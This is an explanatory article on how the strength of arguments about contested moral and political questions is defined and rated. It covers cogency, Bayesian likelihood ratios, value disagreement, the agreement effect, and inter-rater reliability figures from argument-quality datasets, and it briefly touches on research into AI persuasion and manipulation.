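# Rating the strength of arguments on contested moral and political questions

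## What does it mean to call an argument strong or weak?

Evaluating an argument means judging how well the reasons offered for a conclusion support it. Teachers do this when they mark essays, courts when they weigh submissions, and voters, more loosely, when they listen to a debate. Several sciences depend on it too. Hahn (2020), in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, points out that educational psychologists cannot improve pupils' arguing without knowing what counts as a good argument, and that social psychologists who study persuasion have to vary the quality of arguments deliberately to separate its effect from other influences. Arguments on moral and political questions are harder to evaluate because the people who score them, called raters (a term that also covers AI models doing the same work), usually have a view on the conclusion, and because specialists disagree with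 one another. Some of the difficulty also comes from the word "strong", which people use for several different properties.

### The parts of an argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) gives a standard philosophical definition of an argument as a structure in which some parts, the premises, offer support to another part, the conclusion.

> A tax on sugary drinks would reduce obesity. So the government should introduce one.

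The conclusion is that the government should tax sugary drinks. The stated premise is a factual claim about what would happen, which good enough studies could in principle settle. That premise alone doesn't give anyone a reason to support the tax, because a person can accept the forecast and still think that obesity is none of the government's business. The argument also depends on an unstated value premise, a premise about what is good, right or more important. Here it is something like "the government should act to reduce obesity", which data on drinks sales cannot establish.

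People normally leave the value premise of an argument unstated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* gives the example of a Humane Society co-ordinator who supported a prison sentence in a dog-fighting case because the usual minor penalties would not deter enough. That argument works only if penalties ought to deter. Someone who thinks the goal of punishment is restitution can reject it without disputing any facts about deterrence.

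### Logical validity and soundness

An argument is logically valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. Validity depends only on form. "All X are Y, Z is X, so Z is Y" is valid whether the topic is human mortality or, as Hahn remarks, the properties of Martians. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true.

The sugar-tax argument is not valid as stated. Adding the value premise does not quite repair it, since a government that should act to reduce obesity might do so by paying for school sports. To get a valid argument one has to make the value premise much stronger:

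> The government should adopt every measure that would reduce obesity. A tax on sugary drinks would reduce obesity. So the government should tax sugary drinks.

The conclusion now follows, but hardly anyone believes the new premise. Food rationing would presumably reduce obesity too, so the premise implies that the government should ration food. Most people would accept the weaker premise that the government has some reason to adopt measures that reduce obesity, but the argument is then invalid again, because other reasons may outweigh this one.

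The same problem affects nearly every argument about what a government should do, which is one reason political arguments are almost never valid as people state them. Another reason is that the factual part usually goes beyond its evidence. In Hahn's example, hearing a car's engine run is a reasonable ground for believing that someone is in the car, though the car may be empty. The sugar-tax argument gets worse if one adds that cola drinkers would switch to beer, whereas a valid argument stays valid whatever premise one adds, a property logicians call monotonicity.

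Deductive validity is of little use for grading arguments, though some philosophers still defend it as a standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites philosophers who think that deductive reasoning is widespread outside specialist circles, and one, Groarke, who would keep validity as the primary criterion of a correct argument. Putting an argument into valid form does expose the hidden premise so that people can dispute it. But any argument becomes valid if one adds the premise "if the stated premises are true, then so is the conclusion". And, as Hahn notes, the argument that a drug is safe because trials found no side effects has the same form whether there was one sloppy trial or fifty thorough ones.

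Soundness raises a further difficulty because it requires true premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of informal logic notes that it is unclear whether one can call moral claims true or false. In practice, people ask whether a moral premise is reasonable.

### Cogency

Informal logic, the study of arguments as they occur in ordinary language, has a looser standard that avoids both problems. Many of its practitioners follow Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair, whose textbook *Logical Self-Defense* appeared in 1977, in testing an argument for acceptability, relevance and sufficiency. An argument that meets all three conditions is cogent. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, define them roughly as follows:

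- **Acceptability:** a premise is acceptable if it is rationally worthy of being believed to be true.
- **Relevance:** a premise is relevant if it contributes to accepting or rejecting the conclusion.
- **Sufficiency:** the premises are sufficient if, together, they give enough support to make it rational to draw the conclusion.

"Sugary drinks are older than television" is acceptable but irrelevant to whether to tax them. "Sugary drinks contribute to obesity" is acceptable and relevant but not sufficient, because it leaves open whether a tax would change what people drink. Many real disputes end up being about sufficiency, because two people can agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether the gain in health is enough to justify the interference. Values also affect judgments of acceptability and relevance, though less obviously.

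In surveying the literature, Wachsmuth and colleagues describe an acceptable premise as one worthy of belief *by the target audience*, but their own definition does not mention the audience. This difference has no practical effect when the premise is about the boiling point of water. It matters for political premises, such as whether the state may steer people's diets, because it determines whether an argument can be cogent for one audience and not for another.

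Cogency, unlike validity, comes in degrees, and for factual claims these can to some extent be calculated. Hahn defends an approach based on Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, P(e|C) / P(e|not-C), which is the probability of the evidence e if the claim C is true, divided by its probability if C is false. Suppose the claim is that taxes cut sales of sugary drinks, and the evidence is that sales fell in a city after it introduced one. If, to use invented numbers, such a fall had a probability of 0.8 if taxes work and 0.2 if they don't, the ratio is 4, and a person who began at 50% should move to 80%. If sales were falling everywhere anyway, so that the fall had a probability of 0.7 even if taxes do nothing, the same person should move only to about 53%. Both arguments rest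 on the same true premise, but the first is much stronger. The method takes its starting points as given, and Hahn accepts that neither logic nor probability can establish that the premises are true. A likelihood ratio is even less able to settle how much lost freedom better health is worth.

### Persuasiveness

Persuasiveness is how far an argument in fact changes the attitudes of a given audience, so it always depends on the audience. The same speech may persuade parents but not shopkeepers, and neither result shows whether the speech *ought* to have persuaded them. Hahn makes this point against the common practice of establishing quality with a pretest that asks a group of people which arguments seem strong to them. The pretest records their opinions, which may be wrong.

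An argument can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. The following four arguments all have the conclusion that the government should tax sugary drinks.

| Premises | Logically valid? | Sound? | Cogent? | Persuasive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government should adopt every measure that reduces obesity, and this tax would reduce it. | Yes | Only if the sweeping value premise is true | No, because that premise is not acceptable | Seldom |
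| The government should tax sugary drinks. | Yes | Yes, if the conclusion is true | No, because it offers no independent reason | No |
| Sugar intake fell in cities with a tax and held steady in similar cities without one. Heavy intake causes disease, and the tax costs households little. | No | No | Plausibly, if the reports are accurate | To some people, though hardly to a firm opponent of state interference |
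| My cousin lost ten kilos after her corner shop doubled the price of cola. | No | No | No, because one case is too few | Quite possibly |

An argument can be sound, which is the highest standard in classical logic, and still give no one a reason to accept its conclusion. One example is the circular argument "Sugar taxes are right, therefore sugar taxes are right." It is valid because its premise repeats its conclusion, and if sugar taxes are in fact right, its premise is true and the argument is sound.

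The empirical evidence is mixed on whether cogent arguments also tend to persuade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which good arguments often sway people, but also research suggesting that arguments do little to change beliefs people regard as part of who they are, especially political and religious ones.

### The taxonomy of Wachsmuth and colleagues

To score hundreds or thousands of arguments, researchers need these distinctions in a form that raters can apply. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 103 datasets on argument quality and describes the 2017 taxonomy of Wachsmuth and colleagues as the one researchers most commonly adopt. The taxonomy has three main dimensions, which correspond to the old disciplines of logic, rhetoric and dialectic (the art of settling disagreements through discussion).

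| Dimension | Question for the rater | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency (logical) | Do acceptable premises give relevant and sufficient support to the conclusion? | Local acceptability, local relevance, local sufficiency |
| Effectiveness (rhetorical) | Does the text persuade its target audience, or strengthen existing agreement? | Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriateness, arrangement |
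| Reasonableness (dialectical) | Does the text help to resolve the issue in a way that the audience can accept? | Global acceptability, global relevance, global sufficiency |

"Local" here refers to a single argument and "global" to its place in the wider discussion. An argument is globally sufficient, for instance, if it adequately rebuts foreseeable counterarguments. A speech for the sugar tax might be cogent and still score badly on this dimension if the speaker ignores the obvious objection that such a tax falls hardest on the poor. The scheme has fifteen dimensions, including a score for overall quality. Some researchers add a fourth family, deliberative norms, which includes civility and concern for the common good.

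Wachsmuth and colleagues deliberately left "strength" out of their scheme because its definition is unclear. Some theorists more or less equate it with cogency, while others tie it to success with an audience. Decades ago, the philosopher Chaïm Perelman asked whether a strong argument is one that wins the audience over or one that ought to.

The dimensions are easier to separate in theory than in ratings. Wachsmuth and colleagues had three experts score texts from online debate portals from 1 to 3 on every dimension. Across the 304 texts that all three experts considered argumentative, scores for cogency and effectiveness had a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall together perfectly. Cogent arguments may really be more effective, as the theory predicts, or the experts may have formed one general impression of each text and based all their scores on it. The effectiveness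 scores are also only informed guesses about persuasiveness, because the experts judged it by reading the texts and nobody measured whether the texts had changed any minds.

An individual text can score high on one dimension and low on another. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (Lauscher, Ng and colleagues, 2020) describes a forum post that defended censorship on the ground that without it people might challenge "Our Leader's beliefs". On a five-point scale, one trained linguist gave the post 4 for cogency and 1 for effectiveness, while a colleague gave it 4 and 5. The post may well have been ironic, which is a problem for any rating scheme that starts by identifying the conclusion.

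### Two meanings of "validity"

In the social sciences, "validity" can mean that a score measures what it is said to measure. This measurement validity is easily confused with logical validity, but it is a property of tests and ratings rather than of arguments. For example, a questionnaire that reliably identifies logically invalid arguments has high measurement validity.

Wachsmuth and colleagues judged that one well-known set of crowdsourced "convincingness" labels really reflected rhetorical effectiveness. Tests of AI persuasion may also measure something other than what they claim to. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) adapted nine published methods for measuring how persuasive a language model is and ran them on the same fifteen models. Seven different models came first on at least one method, and Claude-Fable-5.1, which led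 on two, came last on another. Among the eight methods that gave stable results, the average correlation between rankings was only 0.25. Stable disagreement on this scale shows that the methods cannot all be measuring the same thing, though even close agreement would not have proved that they measured persuasiveness, since they might all have tracked general ability. Part of the explanation is that some models refused the manipulative tasks and a refusal counted as zero, so the scores mixed a model's ability to persuade with its tendency to refuse.

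### Why AI researchers want strength labels

Developers and regulators want to know whether an AI system changes people's minds by giving them good reasons or by less respectable means. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) say that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny, while manipulation circumvents or weakens the person's capacity to reason. Researchers disagree about how to apply this distinction in practice, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) raises the difficulty that people who simply take someone's word for something also bypass reason, though nobody is manipulating them. One indirect test is to give some people strong arguments and others weak ones for the same conclusion. If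 the strong arguments change attitudes more, researchers take this as a sign that the audience responds to reasons, and so that the AI system persuades at least partly through reasons. This inference requires someone to decide beforehand which arguments are strong. If they decide by asking which arguments people find convincing, the finding that strong arguments persuade more is nearly true by definition.

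## Why do people with different values judge the same argument differently?

Supporters and opponents of a policy usually disagree when researchers ask them which arguments about it are strong. Some of this disagreement is due to bias. But values also have a proper role in several of the judgments that go into a rating, so two careful raters can score the same argument differently without either making a mistake. Capital punishment is a useful example because psychologists have often used it in experiments on how people judge evidence.

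> States that execute murderers have lower murder rates than neighbouring states that do not. So the death penalty deters murder. So states should keep it.

### Where values enter

The last step of this argument needs a value premise, such as "the state should do whatever prevents the most murders". People who think a state may never kill a prisoner reject that premise, so for them the argument isn't cogent even if every figure in it is correct.

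Readers may not even agree on which value an argument appeals to. In one example from *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025), someone defended a multi-party system because it would bring "many new and fresh ideas into the forefront". One annotator connected this with universalism, the concern for everyone's welfare, and another with achievement and personal security. The researchers trained language models to predict, from the text alone, where four annotators would disagree about the values behind an argument. The best model scored 0.80 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.51 for random guessing. Such disagreement is therefore partly predictable and can't all be carelessness, although the model did worst on the values that divided the annotators most.

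People who hold the same values can still weigh them differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people both want to save lives and avoid executing the innocent. They agree that there is a 30% chance that executions deter murder, and that if they do, they save ten lives a year, so the expected saving is three lives a year. They also agree that the courts would wrongly execute one innocent person a year. If one of them thinks a wrongful execution is as bad as one murder, and the other thinks it is as bad as five because the state does the killing, the first will find that the premises support the death penalty and the second will find that they don't.

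Values also affect what counts as relevant. Retributivists believe that punishment should give offenders what they deserve, so they consider murder rates irrelevant. A retributivist may support the death penalty and still think that murder rates are a bad argument for it, so values do more than make people favor arguments whose conclusions they like. Hahn suggests that a reason is relevant to a claim to the extent that accepting the reason requires adjusting one's view of the claim. By that definition, how relevant murder rates are to a policy depends on what else a person believes about punishment. But relevance to a factual claim need not depend on values. In Hahn's example, shoe size is evidence of reading ability because both increase with age.

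### How much evidence is enough

Values can matter even to whether a person accepts the factual claim that the death penalty deters murder. The best-known case for this is the argument from inductive risk, which is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Since evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, they must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and Rudner argues that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had insisted on being, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not set off an uncontrollable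 chain reaction.

Let p be the probability that executions deter murder, A the harm done by acting on that claim if it is false, and R the harm done by failing to act on it if it is true. Acting has the lower expected harm when (1 − p) × A is less than p × R, which means when p is greater than A / (A + R). People who think the two mistakes are equally bad should act once p passes 0.5. People who think executing prisoners to no purpose is nine times as bad as going without a real deterrent should act only once p passes 0.9. If both groups agree that the evidence makes deterrence 75% likely, the first group should act and the second should not.

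The standard reply, from Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), is that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. Suppose that tests on a sample make it probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That probability might be high enough to justify inoculating pet monkeys but too low to justify inoculating children. The hypothesis doesn't specify who will get the vaccine, so it doesn't determine how much harm would result from being wrong. Jeffrey would leave it to whoever has to act to weigh that harm.

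Rudner anticipated this kind of answer. He argued that anyone who announces that the probability is p accepts the hypothesis that it is p, and that accepting this hypothesis also requires a value judgment. I doubt that this works as a general rebuttal, because having a degree of confidence is different from accepting a second claim about that confidence. Jeffrey's skater, who would bet at four to one that the ice will hold, need not first have accepted any hypothesis about probabilities.

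The dispute continues. The philosopher Heather Douglas has defended Rudner's conclusion with the case of dioxin, an industrial chemical suspected of causing cancer. Toxicologists who set a lenient standard of statistical significance risk false alarms and needless costs to industry, while a strict standard risks missing a real danger to public health. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, object that a significance test only helps to establish whether there is a real difference in the data, which is one of many steps towards accepting a scientific claim. They add that social values cannot settle a question the evidence leaves open, and that bringing them in would make scientific consensus harder because people disagree about values too. Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*, and Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive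 risk*, side with Jeffrey.

Someone designing a rating task can avoid part of this dispute by asking raters how probable the evidence makes a factual claim, which they can estimate without deciding how bad an error would be. Raters do have to consider how bad an error would be when they judge whether the evidence is *sufficient* to justify a policy, because a policy is an action. Isaac Levi, another early critic of Rudner, distinguished between accepting a hypothesis as true and acting on it, and even on that view the consequences of error matter to the action. Sufficiency is one of the three conditions of cogency, so people with different values may legitimately give the same political argument different cogency scores.

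### Argument strength on the Bayesian account

The Bayesian account, which Hahn developed with the psychologist Mike Oaksford, can be used to calculate how far two reasonable people can differ over a factual argument. It measures the argument's strength by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. To calculate this, a person has to consider how the evidence could have come about if the claim were false. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't" is a weak argument because nobody would have a disproof whether or not ghosts exist. The argument that a drug is safe because trials found no side effects can be strong, since good trials would probably have found any that existed.

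The ratio doesn't include a person's prior, which is their degree of belief in the claim before seeing the evidence, but the prior affects how much their belief changes. Evidence with a ratio of 3 moves one person from 50% to 75%, another from 90% to 96%, and a third from 5% to 14%. If a questionnaire asks "How much did this argument change your mind?", these three people will give different answers even though they agree about how strong the evidence is.

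People can also disagree about the ratio itself. *The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation* (Corner, 2008) explains that the probabilities in it are degrees of belief, which need not match any counted frequency. For example, suppose a research institute publishes a study reporting that the death penalty deters murder. Two readers have no view on deterrence, so both begin at 0.5. One trusts the institute, while the other suspects that it would have reported deterrence whatever the data showed.

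| | Reader who trusts the institute | Reader who distrusts it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in deterrence beforehand | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of this report if deterrence is real | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability of this report if it is not | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 1.125 |
| Belief in deterrence afterwards | 0.75 | 0.53 |

If both readers start with a prior of 0.5, the study raises the first reader's belief to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75 and the second's to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.53. The study is a fairly strong argument to the first reader and almost worthless to the second. Neither made an error in reasoning, since both applied Bayes' rule correctly to what they believed about the institute.

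One of them may still be mistaken about the institute. The 0.8 figure is an estimate of how often the institute would report deterrence where there is none, and its past publications are evidence about that. If it has regularly published results that embarrassed its own side, 0.8 is probably too high. Hahn defends the Bayesian standard by arguing that people who want accurate beliefs, with inaccuracy measured as squared error, do best by following the rule, but their beliefs can be coherent and still badly informed.

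The likelihood ratio also covers only the argument that the death penalty deters murder. "States should keep the death penalty" is a recommendation, which depends on how good or bad the outcomes are as well as how probable they are. The same is true of slippery slope arguments, such as the claim that allowing assisted dying will lead to involuntary euthanasia. Corner analyses these using decision theory, which combines the probability of each outcome with its value to the person deciding. Two people could therefore agree on how likely assisted dying is to lead to involuntary euthanasia, but judge the argument differently because one of them thinks that outcome is much worse.

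### Is it a bias to rate congenial arguments higher?

The agreement effect is the change in an argument's rating that comes from the rater agreeing or disagreeing with its conclusion. In 1993 the psychologist Jonathan Koehler reported that graduate students in science gave higher ratings to research reports whose conclusions they already believed. He thought they assumed the research had been done properly when they liked the results and became sceptical when they didn't. Researchers have studied how large the effect is and whether experts show less of it, but it is harder to say whether the effect is irrational.

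Koehler accepted that prior beliefs can legitimately affect how people judge the quality of evidence. If a laboratory reports that a stone fell upwards, it is sensible to conclude that something went wrong there. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper took a similar view of the participants in their classic 1979 experiment on capital punishment. They wrote that there could be "no real quarrel" with giving more credit to studies that fit one's expectations, and thought people were at fault only if they had held those expectations more strongly than their earlier evidence warranted.

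The two readers in the worked example had the same opinion about deterrence and differed only in whom they trusted. In real life, though, trust in a research institute often goes with party. A researcher who compared ratings by party would find that one side rated the study higher, and might conclude that these people were defending their politics. In 2020, Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand made this criticism of experiments that vary whether a piece of information favours a participant's political side. These experiments usually also vary whether the information fits what the participant already believes about the facts, so they can't show whether a difference in ratings comes from political motivation or from ordinary reasoning with different prior beliefs. This makes the usual evidence of bias weaker than it looks, but it doesn't show that people are unbiased.

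In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, the philosopher Kelly defends one part of the agreement effect and rejects another. He imagines Socrates offering an argument for the immortality of the soul to Cebes, who doesn't believe in it. In one version, Cebes reasons that the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a flaw. In the other, his disbelief makes him examine the argument more closely than he otherwise would, and he finds a real equivocation. Kelly thinks the first response is generally illegitimate, though he makes an exception for cases like Zeno's proofs that motion is impossible. He defends the second because Cebes rejects the argument for its equivocation, which would be just as good a reason if a believer had found it.

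People's existing beliefs can also affect how they treat data. Suppose a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour. Someone who doubts that executions deter murder will look for another explanation, perhaps that the neighbour is poorer. Someone who already believes in deterrence has no obvious reason to look for one. If the doubter finds a plausible alternative, the figures do support deterrence less strongly for anyone who knows about it. Kelly compares this with science, where researchers put most of their effort into anomalies and spend little time looking for new explanations of what their theory already explains.

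Kelly rejects Lord, Ross and Lepper's suggestion that it is reasonable for people simply to give less weight to unwelcome studies. Suppose two equally reliable authorities contradict each other. A person who believes the first one they hear and discounts the second will reach one conclusion, and a person who does the same but hears them in the opposite order will reach the other. Both people have the same evidence, and it seems absurd that the order in which they happened to hear it should determine what it is reasonable to believe.

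A related charge is double counting. If a person's prior lowers their rating of an argument, and the prior enters again when they combine the argument with what they already believed, they count the same doubt twice. Whether this happens depends on what they do with the rating. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple model that makes the difference clear. In this model, a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one, in effect, tosses a coin.

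Suppose two people both think the institute is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. The probability that it reports deterrence is then 0.75 if deterrence is real (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) and 0.25 if it is not (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5). The likelihood ratio is 3, whatever the person believes about deterrence. A believer who started at 80% should move to 92%, and a sceptic who started at 20% should move to 43%. Their trust in the institute should also change, because the more likely its report is to be true, the more likely the institute is to be reliable. The believer should now consider the institute 62% likely to be reliable, and the sceptic only 29%.

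So if a researcher asks afterwards "How reliable is this institute?", two rational people who began with the same trust in it will give answers 33 percentage points apart, which is an agreement effect without any bias. But if the question is "How strongly does this report support the claim?", they should give the same answer. The sceptic makes an error if they reason that an institute with a 29% chance of being reliable deserves little weight, and apply this lower trust to the report that caused it. The ratio then falls from 3 to 1.8, and the sceptic ends up at 31% instead of 43%. The lower trust is legitimate for the institute's next report, on some other subject, which should carry a ratio of 1.8 for the sceptic and 4.2 for the believer. Differences in trust can therefore build up over many reports, and two people may disagree sharply about a new argument because of earlier reports on quite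 different subjects.

Collins and colleagues found that people adjust their trust in a source according to whether they expected its claim. Participants judged claims such as "Valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough", attributed to sources such as a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated a source about 0.45 points more reliable after an expected claim and about 1.12 points less reliable after an unexpected one. Participants also found a claim less convincing when it came from an unreliable source, as if they took that source's word as evidence of the opposite. These two results came from different groups of participants, so we can't tell whether anyone distrusted a source because they doubted its claim, and then doubted the claim more because they distrusted the source.

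Logical validity is a cleaner test because it doesn't depend on who is speaking or how probable the conclusion is. Kelly cites evidence that people are better at detecting the same fallacy when they disbelieve its conclusion than when they believe it. When their ratings differ for this reason, the more generous one is wrong. People who find real faults in their opponents' arguments may be rating those arguments correctly but overlooking similar faults in arguments for their own side. Kelly concludes that someone who knows about this tendency should be less confident in the beliefs that have benefited from it, while someone who has never heard of it may be reasonable in believing what their evidence supports.

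Other philosophers go further in defending the people involved. Dorst argues that evidence pointing in one direction is often easier to recognise than evidence pointing in the other, so a long series of individually rational updates can predictably drive people apart. *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers* argues that polarization need not reflect any irrationality in individuals, and that an echo chamber may even be a person's best defence against systematic deception. These arguments are relevant to whether the rater is to blame, but they are less help to a researcher who wants to use the ratings to measure argument quality. If a score partly reflects whom the rater trusts, it is a less valid measure of that quality, however reasonable the trust may be.

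### What a rating could mean

This stems from a disagreement about what raters are trying to report. One view is that an argument's strength is a fact that does not depend on anyone's values, so a rating can be correct or incorrect. Hahn comes closest to this view. She describes a project in which analysts referee newspaper opinion pieces, using only criteria that anyone who cares about accuracy could accept. In practice, much of their work consists of looking for inconsistencies. This is useful, but a consistent case for the death penalty and a consistent case against it can both pass and still differ in their value premises. A moral realist, who believes that there are moral facts, will say that one set of premises is correct. But philosophers have no agreed method for finding out which, so a researcher could not tell the accurate raters from the others.

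On another view, a rating reports the rater's own response, roughly "I find this convincing". This avoids disputes about moral facts, but raters can then be wrong only if they misreport their reaction. Someone who gives top marks to an anecdote about one cousin's weight loss would have made no mistake about the anecdote, and two people who rate an argument 2 and 9 wouldn't really disagree. Hahn's objection to pretests also applies here. The fact that people find an argument convincing doesn't show that they should, just as litter in the street doesn't show that people should drop it.

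Kelly notes that some philosophers try to improve on this by asking how an ideal audience of neutral people would respond. But Cebes found the equivocation only because he disbelieved the conclusion, and a neutral audience might well have missed it and been persuaded by a bad argument. For the same reason, a panel of undecided raters isn't automatically better than a panel of opponents.

The remaining view is that an argument is strong or weak relative to a set of values. The deterrence argument, for example, might be strong *given that preventing murders matters most*, and a retributivist and an abolitionist could both agree to that although neither holds that value. This view fits value pluralism, the position that there are several genuine values with no single correct ranking, which Homayounirad and colleagues cite as a reason to treat some moral disagreement as legitimate difference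 rather than error. I think it is the most workable of the three views for political arguments, but it lets too many arguments count as strong. The argument for rationing food is excellent if we assume that the government should adopt every measure that reduces obesity. Researchers can limit the problem by using only values that real groups of people hold. Even then, a well-reasoned argument for a cruel policy will score highly relative to cruel values, and there is no agreed set of values for scoring an argument that people should give up those values.

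## How closely do raters agree?

Raters give the same political argument different scores, as we should expect if careful people can legitimately disagree about its strength. Inter-rater reliability is how closely their scores match, beyond chance. Researchers measure it because nobody can learn much about an argument from a score that depends mostly on who gave it. For arguments on contested questions, reliability is low by the usual standards of social science, even among specialists.

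### Krippendorff's alpha

The obvious measure is the percentage of arguments on which two raters agree, but this can be misleading. If two people each reject nine arguments in ten without reading them, they will still agree about 82% of the time. Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar, developed a coefficient called alpha that takes account of this:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement between ratings of the same argument. D_e is the disagreement we would expect if we randomly shuffled all the ratings among the arguments. Alpha is 1 if the raters agree perfectly, 0 if they agree only as much as chance would produce, and negative if they agree less than that.

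*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example with two raters, Meg and Owen. We can imagine them judging ten arguments, where 1 means "good enough" and 0 means "not good enough".

| Arguments | Meg's rating | Owen's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 3 and 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 4, 5, 7, 8 and 10 | 0 | 0 |

Meg and Owen disagree about arguments 1, 3, 6 and 9, so D_o is 0.4. Together they gave fourteen 0s and six 1s. Two ratings drawn at random from these twenty would differ with probability (2 × 14 × 6) / (20 × 19), which is 0.442, so alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.442, or about 0.095. Meg and Owen agree on 60% of the arguments, but they would agree on about 56% if the same twenty ratings were assigned at random.

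On a scale with more than two points, researchers can count large disagreements more heavily than small ones, often by squaring the difference, so that a 1 against a 3 counts four times as much as a 1 against a 2. This choice can change alpha a great deal. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, describe five raters who scored forty newspaper articles from 0 to 3 on how likely they made an election challenger seem to win. Alpha was 0.76 when near misses counted as partial agreement and 0.48 when every difference counted as complete disagreement. Small gaps between the alphas of different studies therefore mean little. The number of raters doesn't raise or lower alpha. Social scientists commonly want an alpha of at least 0.8, and draw only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.8.

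### Agreement about debate arguments

Romberg and colleagues used alpha to compare different kinds of raters on the same arguments. The arguments came from two collections of online debate posts. The first is the Dagstuhl corpus, the 304 texts that Wachsmuth and colleagues scored for their taxonomy. Students new to the subject and crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, later scored the same texts. The second is GAQCorpus, from which Romberg and colleagues used 538 arguments that both linguists and crowd workers had scored.

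| Raters | Cogency | Effectiveness | Reasonableness | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dagstuhl, three experts | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Dagstuhl, students | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Dagstuhl, crowd workers | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Dagstuhl, all groups pooled | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| GAQCorpus, experts | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| GAQCorpus, crowd workers | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

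All of these figures are well below 0.667. The Dagstuhl experts agreed most, but they had written the taxonomy they were applying, an advantage other raters would lack. The GAQCorpus experts, who had advanced degrees in linguistics and had trained for the task, reached only 0.25 on overall quality. They agreed least on cogency, the logical dimension, which might seem the easiest to agree on.

Alpha is lower for the three Dagstuhl groups pooled together than for any single group, so the groups also differed from one another in how they scored.

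An even larger collection gives a similar result. For *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (Gretz, Friedman and colleagues, 2019), IBM gathered 30,497 short arguments on 71 controversial topics, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, and had ten crowd workers judge each one. To keep the task simple, IBM asked a yes-or-no question: would you recommend that a friend use this argument as it stands in a speech on the topic, regardless of your own opinion? The workers' average agreement was 0.12, compared with 0.83 when they had to say which side each argument took. Both figures are averages of Cohen's kappa, which, like alpha, allows for chance agreement, so they are only roughly comparable with the alphas in the table.

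Inattention can't explain why the crowd workers agreed so little about quality (0.12), because their agreement on which side each argument supported (0.83) shows that they had read the arguments closely enough to tell. IBM had also recruited only workers who agreed well with others on earlier tasks, and had removed those who failed more than a fifth of its hidden test questions.

### Why do raters agree about school essays?

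Raters can agree very closely about some argumentative writing. For *A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure*, Stahl, Michel and colleagues (2024) had two specialists in language education score essays by German fifth-graders and ninth-graders on a seven-point scale. On the 120 essays used to test agreement, alpha was 0.95 for both overall quality and content, and 0.92 for style. It was lowest, at 0.77, for whether the essay fitted the assigned topic.

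The essays differ from the debate posts in several ways, any of which could have raised agreement. The essay raters had more training together. They had discussed their differences over thirty pilot texts and had already spent an earlier phase of the project marking the structure of the essays. The project had started with three raters and kept the two who marked structure most reliably. But training can't be enough by itself, because the GAQCorpus experts also studied guidelines, met to compare their scores and went through a long series of pilots.

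A clearer rubric seems to improve agreement. Ng, Lauscher and colleagues (2020), in *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment*, kept four of the fifteen Dagstuhl dimensions and turned the rest into plain questions, such as "Are the justifications relevant to the author's point?" They had crowd workers score 200 of the Dagstuhl texts. Alpha between the average crowd score and the experts' score was 0.55 for overall quality, compared with 0.43 for crowd workers who used the original scheme. For reasonableness, it rose from 0.13 to 0.48. These figures are higher than most in the table partly because they compare averages, which are less noisy than individual ratings. IBM's single question was even simpler but produced very little agreement, so a rubric can probably also be too vague.

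Agreement also depends on the type of text, though the evidence is mixed. With the simplified scheme, alpha between the average expert and average crowd scores was 0.19 for debate posts, 0.33 for restaurant reviews and 0.53 for answers on a question-and-answer site. In the pilots, however, agreement among the experts was about the same for all three types, between 0.29 and 0.34. Raters scored the debate posts first, then the answers, then the reviews, so practice may explain some of the improvement on the answers, although agreement dropped again on the reviews.

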